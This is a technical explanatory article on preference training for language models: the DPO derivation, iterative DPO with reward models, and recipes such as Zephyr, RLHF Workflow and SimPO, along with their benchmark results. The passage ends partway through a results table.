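# Iterative DPO, self-play and self-rewarding training as low-cost substitutes for online RLHF

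## Preference training and why online RLHF is expensive

Iterative direct preference optimization (DPO), self-play fine-tuning and self-rewarding training improve a language model using pairs of answers, at least one of which the model wrote itself. Academic groups and some industry labs developed them from late 2023 as cheaper substitutes for online reinforcement learning from human feedback (online RLHF). Online RLHF trains a model on answers it has just produced, which a second model scores. It works well, and companies used it to turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT, but it is expensive and awkward to run. The substitutes also train on the model's own answers, but they collect them in a few large batches and usually replace reinforcement learning with DPO, a simple loss function.

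### Preference pairs and the reward model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying these token probabilities gives the probability of any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Researchers call the model in training, viewed as a distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over answers, the policy. Pretraining on large amounts of text gives a policy that continues documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce example answers, so that it responds to questions in roughly the right manner. But someone has to supply every example, and the training doesn't show what a bad answer looks like.

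*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) notes that people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to give one an absolute score. Preference training therefore uses comparisons. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. For OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which set the pattern for later work, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so any single pair is noisy evidence.

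To turn choices into something a computer can maximise, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO relies on this property. The model is a simplification, because no set of scores can reproduce people's choices if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Dong and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation.

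A reward model estimates the hidden scores. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs one number, and training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. The policy should then learn to write answers that score highly, subject to a restraint:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

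Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy, usually taken after SFT. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model considers unlikely. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly this divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy could learn to produce answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, for which the reward scores mean little, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

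Online RLHF is expensive mostly because this objective averages over answers drawn from $\pi$, the model being trained, so each update makes the previous sample of answers slightly out of date. Ordinary gradient descent also can't differentiate through the sampling of discrete tokens, so the standard solution is reinforcement learning.

### One step of PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the usual algorithm. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) counts four models as the minimum for running it:

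- the policy, or actor, which generates the answers;
- the reward model, which scores each finished answer;
- the reference model, which supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty;
- the value model, or critic, which estimates from each point in an answer how much reward is still to come.

In each step, the policy first generates answers to a batch of prompts, one token at a time. The other three models then process the finished answers. The reward model's score is normally added only at the last token, while the KL penalty applies at every token. Comparing these rewards with the value model's predictions gives each token an advantage $A_t$, which measures how much better the result was than predicted. The policy's update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, and the value model's update corrects its predictions.

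PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. For each token it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's present probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage exerts no further pull once its probability has risen by a fifth. The new weights then go to the software that generates answers, and the next step starts with fresh samples. A typical run has hundreds of such steps, according to *OPPO* (2025).

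Generation tends to take the most time because the policy needs one forward pass for every token it writes, whereas the reward, reference and value models can each process a complete answer in a single pass. *Jet-RL* (2026) identifies generation as the most resource-intensive part of the pipeline. A few long answers can hold up a whole batch. The extra models take up memory too, and the value model alone is typically about as large as the policy. Dong and colleagues also describe the search for good PPO settings as generally infeasible at the scale of language models. Small experiments were still practical, and *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports PPO runs of about 16 hours on two GPUs, with compressed weights and small trainable adapters in place of full training.

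*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It still needs many fresh answers at every step, and the original mathematics experiments used 64 per question.

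### From the objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same objective leads to a loss that needs neither a separate reward model nor any sampling during training. Their argument starts from the fact that the objective has an exact solution. Define a distribution that re-weights the reference model by reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

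The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this expression into the objective gives, for a single prompt, $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. The re-weighting can be severe. With $\beta = 0.1$, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

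The formula alone does not help, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and nobody can compute it. The Bradley-Terry model, however, uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels. What remains is the probability of a human choice in terms of two language models:

$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

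The last step puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and adjusts it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

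The implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ scores an answer by how much more or less likely the policy is to write it than the reference model is. DPO therefore still fits a reward model to the preferences, but the same network is both the policy and the reward model.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model. For a given preference pair, both log-ratios are then zero, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=0.693$. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, the implicit rewards become 0.2 and −0.3, the margin between them is 0.5, and the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(0.5)=0.474$. The pair also has less effect on the weights, because its gradient is scaled by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.38. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still orders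 wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

DPO and the two-stage method, which trains a reward model first, would produce the same policy given unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In the first experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and single-turn dialogue.

### Zephyr and the opening of preference training

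DPO was appealing in practice because it needs little beyond ordinary fine-tuning: a file of preference pairs, a frozen reference model and a loss that fits in a few lines of code. A university group that could already run SFT could run DPO. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert regards this lower barrier to entry as DPO's most important effect and credits the method with starting an academic movement. DPO took a few months to catch on after the paper's release in May 2023, while people worked out suitable data and settings, particularly the surprisingly low learning rates it requires.

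The model that started the wave came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and others could copy the whole recipe. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 200,000 dialogues that GPT-3.5 had generated. The preference stage used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 had rated four answers to each prompt, all written by a mix of other models. The highest-rated answer became the chosen one, and a random pick from the other three became the rejected one. DPO then ran with $\beta$ at 0.1 and a peak learning rate 40 times lower than in the SFT stage. The recipe needed no new human labels and no sampling from the model during training, and a training run took two to four hours on 16 data-centre GPUs.

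Zephyr-7B scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, against 6.86 for Llama2-Chat-70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback. In a comparison of shorter runs, the model scored 6.64 after SFT alone. A second round of SFT on only the best UltraFeedback answers lowered the score to 6.19, while one pass of DPO over the same dataset raised it to 7.00, so the gain came from contrasting good answers with worse ones rather than only imitating the good ones. DPO without the initial SFT reached only 4.76, partly because the model never learned the format of a conversation. The finished model remained much weaker than the proprietary models of the day in mathematics and coding, and the project did not address safety.

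GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the test, and Tunstall and colleagues list its known bias towards models trained on its output as their main limitation. Most work on low-cost preference training has the same setup. Results usually come from three chat benchmarks, and a language model judges all three.

| Benchmark | Prompts | What the judge model does | Model pairs it clearly separates |
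|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions in 8 categories | Marks each answer from 1 to 10 | 22.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 single instructions | Compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2% |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult user prompts | Compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model | 87.4% |

MT-Bench is the oldest of them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave model judges credibility by finding that GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. The figures in the last column come from the Arena-Hard paper, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). They give the share of pairs among 20 leading models whose confidence intervals did not overlap. By that measure, MT-Bench seldom separated good models,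 so small differences in its scores deserve little weight.

AlpacaEval 2 reports a win rate, the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model's answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this raw rate is easy to inflate. One GPT-4 model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. The paper corrects for length by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with separate terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then setting the length term to zero. For the same concise and detailed answers, the length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models, was 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the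 raw rate. Zephyr's AlpacaEval score of 90.6% comes from the first version of the test, which compared models with a much weaker baseline, so it is not comparable with later figures.

### Whose answers, whose labels, and how often

Preference training involves three separate choices that discussions of DPO and PPO often conflate: which model's answers to train on, who or what labels them, and how often to sample new ones. On-policy answers come from the current version of the model being trained (the policy), while off-policy answers come from an older version or another model. Whatever the source of the answers, a person, a reward model, a stronger language model or the policy itself can label them. Offline training uses a fixed set of answers, iterative training samples new ones once per round, semi-online training every few updates, and online training at every update.

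These choices can be combined freely. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) describes an earlier method, Online AI Feedback, in which the current model writes both answers and another AI system picks the better one at each iteration. This method is on-policy and uses no human labels. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues originally proposed having people compare answers from the SFT model, though they expected practitioners to reuse public datasets instead.

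| Method | Who writes the answers | Who labels them | When new answers arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO as first proposed | The SFT model | People | Never |
| Zephyr | Other models | GPT-4 | Never |
| Online AI Feedback | The current model | Another AI system | Each iteration |
| PPO-based RLHF | The current model | A reward model | Every update |

The table's distinctions are not always clear-cut, for two reasons. First, answers from the SFT model are on-policy at the first update and become less so with every later one. Terminology therefore varies. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, calls answers that the model wrote before training "off-policy" and reserves "offline" for those already in the dataset. Second, answers and human judgments can be updated at different rates. In OpenAI's 2022 work, PPO sampled new answers throughout, but most of the human comparisons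 used to train the reward model were of answers from SFT models. Anthropic went further and retrained both its reward model and its policy roughly every week on fresh human feedback, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024).

Zephyr's preference stage was convenient because it was offline and off-policy, but its pairs recorded differences between answers that other models had written. If the policy has a fault that those models do not share, such as a recurring slip in arithmetic, no pair contains the fault and no gradient acts on it directly. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes the general problem as a distribution shift, in which the policy learns from one distribution of answers but has to act on its own distribution when used. The shift can be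 very large. Dong and colleagues cite an RLHF run at Anthropic in which the average ratio between the trained and the initial model's probabilities exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. They conclude that a dataset collected in advance is unlikely to be enough to find the best policy.

It is harder to say how much this hurt performance in practice. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained 13-billion-parameter models with both methods on five preference datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across 11 benchmarks. Its advantage was largest in coding, safety and reasoning, but it scored 2.5 points lower than DPO in truthfulness. On UltraFeedback, the best of the datasets, the SFT model averaged 56.8, DPO 61.0 and PPO 62.2, so DPO recovered about 78% of PPO's gain without generating any answers during training. The choice of data mattered much more than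 the choice of algorithm, since DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the dataset. PPO differed from DPO both in its learning rule and in training on the model's own fresh answers, so the 0.7 points could come from either difference.

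## Iterative DPO with a separate reward model

Iterative DPO keeps DPO's loss and changes only where the answers come from. In each round, the policy generates new answers, a separate reward model scores them, and DPO trains on pairs built from the scores. This brings back the reward model that Rafailov and colleagues had removed, but uses it only to label data between training runs.

### One round, step by step

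Each round starts with a batch of prompts, often about 20,000. The current policy generates several answers to each prompt, usually between 4 and 16. Sampling at a fairly high temperature flattens the token probabilities, so the answers differ more. The reward model scores every answer, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The other answers are discarded, as is any prompt whose answers all tie. DPO then trains the policy on the pairs, and the updated policy generates the answers for the next round.

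```
Input: SFT model π_0, reward model r, prompt batches D_1 ... D_T,
       answers per prompt n, DPO coefficient β

π ← π_0
for t = 1 ... T:
    pairs ← empty list
    for each prompt x in D_t:
        sample y_1 ... y_n from π(· | x)
        compute the scores r(x, y_1) ... r(x, y_n)
        if all scores are equal: skip x
        y_c ← answer with the highest score
        y_r ← answer with the lowest score
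        add (x, y_c, y_r) to pairs
    π ← result of DPO on pairs, starting from π, with reference model π_0
return the policy, from any round, that does best on held-out prompts
```

Generation, scoring and training run one after another, as separate programs that pass files to each other. Dong and colleagues recommend separate software installations for generation and training in *online rlhf*, the code they released with *RLHF Workflow*. There is no value model, and the reward model never has to share memory with a policy that is being trained. The drawback is that by the end of a round, the policy is training on stale answers, generated before the round's first update.

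The reward model usually stays fixed, so later rounds add no new human judgments. The policy can still learn from them, because the reward model uses what it learned from the old judgments to score the policy's current answers, including answers with faults that never appeared in the original dataset. This works only if the reward model is better at judging unfamiliar answers than the policy is at writing them, which Dong and colleagues conjecture is usually the case.

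### Three early versions

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, introduced the name "iterative DPO", though mainly as a comparison for a loss of their own. Their Pairwise Cringe Loss trains the model to imitate the chosen answer. For each token of the rejected answer, it samples an alternative from the five other tokens that the model ranks highest at that point, and pushes the rejected token's score below the alternative's. A gate fades out the whole loss once the chosen answer is sufficiently more probable than the rejected one:

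$$\mathcal{L}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{b-M}{\tau}\right)\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitate}}(y_c)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cringe}}(y_r)\Big],\qquad M=\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi(y_r\mid x)$$

The constants $b$ and $\tau$ determine where and how sharply the gate closes, and $\alpha$ weights the penalty on the rejected answer. The loss has no reference model and no KL penalty.

Pairwise Cringe Optimization puts this loss in a loop. The model first trains on human preference pairs. It then writes four answers to each new prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst to form a new pair. A second training run starts again from the SFT model and uses both the human pairs and the new ones. Xu and colleagues tested the loop on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate was 36.7% after SFT,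 48.5% with PPO and 50.2% with DPO. A second round raised DPO to 53.6% and Pairwise Cringe from 52.0% to 54.7%. That round also added 20,000 prompts, twice as many as in the human dataset, so some of DPO's 3.4-point gain may come from having more data.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, compared offline and iterative DPO using the same number of labels. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model, and a 13-billion-parameter reward model, UltraRM-13B, supplied the preference labels in place of humans. Offline DPO received 77,000 labelled pairs in advance. Iterative DPO started with 25,000 and collected the other 52,000 over three rounds, each time comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the initial model. A third method trained its own reward model on the labels collected in advance and used it to select the policy's new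 answers in several steps, without further labels from UltraRM-13B.

| Method | Labels from the judge | Judge's average score | GPT-4 verdicts against offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen answers | In advance | 0.27 | – |
| Offline DPO | In advance | 2.15 | – |
| Multi-step sampling with a learned reward model | In advance | 2.59 | 37 wins, 24 losses, 39 ties |
| Iterative DPO | One third in advance, the rest during training | 2.67 | 42 wins, 13 losses, 45 ties |

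GPT-4 judged answers to 100 prompts for each comparison. Using the learned reward model gave 85% of iterative DPO's advantage over offline DPO in GPT-4's scores, with no new labels during training. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from training on newer answers, and little came from new labels for them.

Xiong and colleagues also explain why several small steps can work when one large step fails. The ideal policy re-weights the initial model by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the best answers score one point above a typical answer. A sampler that draws from the initial model and keeps answers in proportion to their weight would then accept only about 1 in 22,000. If the sampler instead passes through eleven intermediate policies, each slightly more selective than the last, it can accept more than a third of the answers at every step.

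Snorkel AI showed in early 2024 that the ranker can be very small. Its loop started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and used only the prompts from UltraFeedback. The model generated five answers to each prompt, and PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter ranker that compares answers two at a time, picked the highest- and lowest-ranked. After three rounds, the model scored 30.2% on AlpacaEval 2, the best result for an open base model at the time. Snorkel AI warned that both the benchmark's judge and PairRM might favour long answers, and the length-controlled win rate was lower, at 26.4%.

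### The RLHF Workflow recipe

Dong and colleagues turned these ideas into a recipe that others could reproduce from public data. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B themselves to obtain the SFT model, and trained a reward model of the same size on a broad mixture of public preference datasets. A scalar reward model needed less compute than a pairwise one, since eight answers need eight scores but allow 28 comparisons. They split 60,000 prompts evenly across three rounds. In each round, they ran DPO for two epochs (passes over the data), with $\beta$ at 0.1 and a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$.

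The SFT model had a length-controlled win rate of 10.2% on AlpacaEval 2. Offline DPO raised this to 22.5% and iterative DPO to 31.3%, so offline DPO achieved 58% of iterative DPO's improvement.

The paper is inconsistent about how many answers the policy generated per prompt. It describes each pair as the best and worst of 8, but one version gives the number of answers generated per round as 20,000 × 8 and another gives it as 20,000 × 16. The figures would agree if the policy generated one set of 8 for the chosen answer and a second set for the rejected one, but the paper doesn't describe this. For anyone copying the pairing rule, 8 is the better-supported number. The example commands in *online rlhf* use only 4.

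The choice of reward model mattered as much as the loop. When Dong and colleagues repeated the training with UltraRM-13B, the length-controlled win rate was only 20.7%, slightly below offline DPO. UltraRM's scores had a correlation of 0.19 with answer length, against 0.06 for the new reward model, and the resulting policy wrote answers about 14% longer. UltraRM was also much worse at scoring reasoning, with 62.4% accuracy on that part of a standard test against 86.4%. A biased reward model can evidently cancel all the gains from training on fresh answers. Subtracting a length penalty from the new model's scores raised the win rate further, to 38.1%.

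### Choosing the pair

Pairing the best answer with the worst is the usual rule, but the theory doesn't single it out. Suppose that chosen answers come from a distribution $p_c$ and rejected ones, independently, from $p_r$. With unlimited data, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_c(y\mid x)}{p_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

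*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that if $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the policy becomes $p_c$. The paper concludes that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can learn, and that making the rejected answers worse helps little once the contrast is clear enough. It also cites earlier experiments in which picking the rejected answer at random worked about as well as using the worst one.

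*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) considers the reverse problem of which rejected answers would lead DPO to a desired policy $\pi^*$ if the chosen answers came from the reference model. Solving the formula above for $p_r$ gives $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi^*)^{\beta}$, up to a constant. With $\beta = 0.1$, the required contrast is mild. Ignoring the constant, an answer that $\pi^*$ makes 1,000 times more likely than the reference model does should still appear among the rejected answers about half as often as the reference model would write it.

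The most thorough experiment is by Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They sampled 200 answers per prompt from each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. From each set of 200, they selected the best answer, the worst, and those closest to the mean reward and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then ran DPO separately on each model for each of the 21 possible pairings of these seven answers.

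Pairing an answer two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it generally worked best. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best answer with the worst. Pairs with a small gap did badly. For example, pairing answers two and one standard deviations above the mean gave 34.6%. Pairing the best answer with the worst produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting.

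This problem hardly affects the usual loops, because extreme rejected answers appear only when someone samples far more than most recipes do. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of 8 answers lies on average 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, the worst of 16 lies 1.8 below, and the worst of 200 lies 2.7 below. For very large samples, Xiao and colleagues suggest choosing the best of all the answers but rejecting the worst of a random five. With 400 answers per prompt, their rule scored 49.1%, while pairing the best answer with the worst scored 42.0%. An earlier project had reported 48.2% for DPO with only five answers per prompt, so generating 80 times as much text added only 0.9 percentage points. All of these results come from a single round of training.

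DPO also ignores how much better the chosen answer is, although a reward model supplies that information. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, describe a loss from NVIDIA that uses it. Their method minimises a distance $\mathbb{D}$ between the gap in implicit rewards and the gap in the reward model's scores, multiplied by a constant $\eta$:

$$\mathbb{D}\Big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\;\Big\|\;\eta\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

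Ordinary DPO is the special case in which the target gap is infinite, so it keeps pushing two nearly equal answers apart. For such a pair, the reward-aware loss stops once the gap reaches its small target.

Near-ties are common when one model writes both answers. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured a similarity of 0.86 between chosen and rejected answers when Mistral-7B wrote both, compared with 0.64 for the answers in UltraFeedback. A higher sampling temperature should make the answers more varied, but there is little evidence on which setting is best. Dong and colleagues used 1.0 and 0.7, and Xiao and colleagues used 0.8, but neither group compared alternatives.

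### What carries over between rounds

A loop can keep the SFT model as its reference throughout or replace it each round with the latest policy. Xiong and colleagues and Dong and colleagues keep it fixed, while Snorkel AI and Shen and colleagues update it. The choice changes the objective. If the reward model stays the same and every round reaches its optimum, a fixed reference gives the same target each time, $\pi_0 e^{r/\beta}$, and further rounds only help the policy get closer to it. With an updated reference the re-weightings multiply, and after $T$ rounds the policy is

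$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,T\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Three rounds with $\beta$ at 0.1 thus amount to one round with $\beta$ at 0.033, and the constraint keeps weakening with each round. This may help if the reward model is reliable, or do harm if it isn't. Shen and colleagues suspect that updating the reference partly explains why more rounds helped in their experiments, but each round also used fresher answers, so the two effects haven't been separated.

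Methods also differ in how they treat old pairs. Xu and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues restart from the initial model and train on everything collected so far. Dong and colleagues continue from the previous round's policy, and report that this halved the training time without harming performance. Training each round only on its new pairs would explain this reduction. With three rounds of 20,000 new pairs each, restarting means processing 120,000 pairs in all (20,000, then 40,000, then 60,000), while continuing means processing 60,000.

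Most recipes use new prompts in each round, but none of these projects compared this with reusing old ones. There is better evidence on which prompts to use. Sun and colleagues found that real user prompts, similar to those in the test, led to higher rewards than synthetic prompts from a different distribution. Shen and colleagues had the policy write new prompts modelled on UltraFeedback's, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 23.7% to 26.0%. These results are compatible if a prompt's similarity to the intended use matters more than who or what wrote it.

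### An added likelihood term

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between two answers, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Raising the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and lowering the rejected answer's by 3 gives the same loss as lowering them by 2 and 7. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), which applied the loop to step-by-step reasoning, guards against this by adding a term that rewards the model for keeping the chosen answer probable:

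$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\frac{\lambda}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$$

Here $|y_c|$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. How much the term helps seems to depend on the rest of the loss. Shen and colleagues found that it made only a marginal difference to ordinary iterative DPO on chat benchmarks. It clearly helped when they combined it with a modified DPO loss, which requires a wider margin on pairs where the reference model already gives the chosen answer a higher probability. Without the term, the modified loss lowered the probability of both answers.

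*Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the added term also has shortcomings, and proposes a bounded loss that guarantees a minimum probability for the chosen answer and is less sensitive to the rejected one. Its experiments cover only offline training, so it is still unclear whether this loss helps over several rounds.

### Deliberate exploration

Comparisons between answers sampled only from the current policy give no information about answers it never writes. If all of its answers are long, for instance, no pair can show that a short one would have been better. Xiong and colleagues address this in their theory by using two policies. The main policy is the best guess from all comparisons so far. The second, which they call the enhancer, is chosen to produce answers whose comparison with the main policy's would be most informative.

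Their analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features $\phi$ of the prompt and answer. The uncertainty about how the two policies compare is then proportional to

$$\big\|\phi(x,\pi^2)-\phi(x,\pi^1)\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$$

where $\pi^1$ is the main policy, $\pi^2$ the enhancer, $\phi(x,\pi)$ the average features of a policy's answers, and $\Sigma$ a matrix that records which feature differences earlier pairs have covered. The expression is large when the policies differ in a way that few pairs have tested. The enhancer maximises it, but may move away from the main policy only as far as the expected information justifies. With this rule, a number of comparisons on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, is enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable objective. Without exploration, the guarantee also requires the starting dataset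 to cover the relevant answers well.

Nobody can compute this uncertainty exactly for a large neural network, so practitioners use rough substitutes. Anthropic compared answers from checkpoints saved at different points in training, and Meta varied the sampling temperature for Llama 2. Another substitute is choosing the best of $n$ answers, which produces a different policy that stays close to the original. The KL divergence between the two is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 1.2 for eight answers. Dong and colleagues likewise justify pairing the best answer with the worst as a way to make the two compared policies differ as much as possible.

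*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) encourages exploration by adding a bonus term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of answers typical of the reference model. Because DPO ties probabilities to rewards, this amounts to an optimistic assumption that less familiar answers may be better.

The practical benefit of deliberate exploration is uncertain. Xiong and colleagues' experiments compare iterative with offline training, and don't separate the effect of exploring from that of using newer answers. The theory also assumes that the true judge labels each new comparison. When a frozen reward model labels them instead, exploration can help the policy find answers that the reward model already rates highly, but it can't correct the reward model and may lead the policy to answers that the reward model overrates.

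### Industrial use and changes since 2024

Meta was training in rounds before it adopted DPO. For Llama 2, it combined about 1.5 million existing comparisons with 1.4 million collected during training, according to Xiong and colleagues, but trained the policy with PPO and rejection sampling. Llama 3 (2024) switched to DPO. Meta's report describes six rounds of post-training, each with new human comparisons of answers from recent models, followed by SFT and then DPO with an added likelihood term. People labelled the preference pairs, and the reward model selected good answers for SFT. Llama 3 is therefore evidence for using DPO in rounds at large scale, but not for the cheaper practice of having a fixed reward model do all the labelling.

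Recipes from 2025 mostly kept the loop and refined its parts. Besides the new pairing rules and the reward-aware loss, some aimed to reduce sampling. *BEACON* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with iterative DPO and replaced a fixed 16 answers per prompt with a rule that stops sampling when further answers are no longer worthwhile. It tended to need fewer answers in later rounds. In mathematics, some loops replaced the learned reward model with a program that checks the final answer. This removes the reward model's bias towards length but works only where a program can recognise a correct answer.

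## Rebuilding a preference dataset once from the model's own answers

The loop described above can also stop after one round. A developer keeps the prompts from a public preference dataset, discards the answers, and has the model to be trained write new ones. A ranker orders the new answers once, and the developer trains the model on the resulting pairs with ordinary DPO. This adds only one batch of generation and one ranking pass to an offline recipe such as Zephyr's.

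### SimPO's version of UltraFeedback

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) rebuilt UltraFeedback this way for two models that already followed instructions well, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each model wrote five answers to each of about 61,000 prompts at a temperature of 0.8, or roughly 300,000 answers in total. PairRM, the small ranker that Snorkel AI had used, then selected the best and worst answers to each prompt.

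The purpose was to compare loss functions, including a new one called SimPO. It drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, which the model must raise above the rejected answer's by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

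For comparison, Meng and colleagues also trained two weaker models on UltraFeedback's original answers, following the Zephyr recipe. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Answers used | Before | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | UltraFeedback's | 8.4% | 15.1% | 21.5% |
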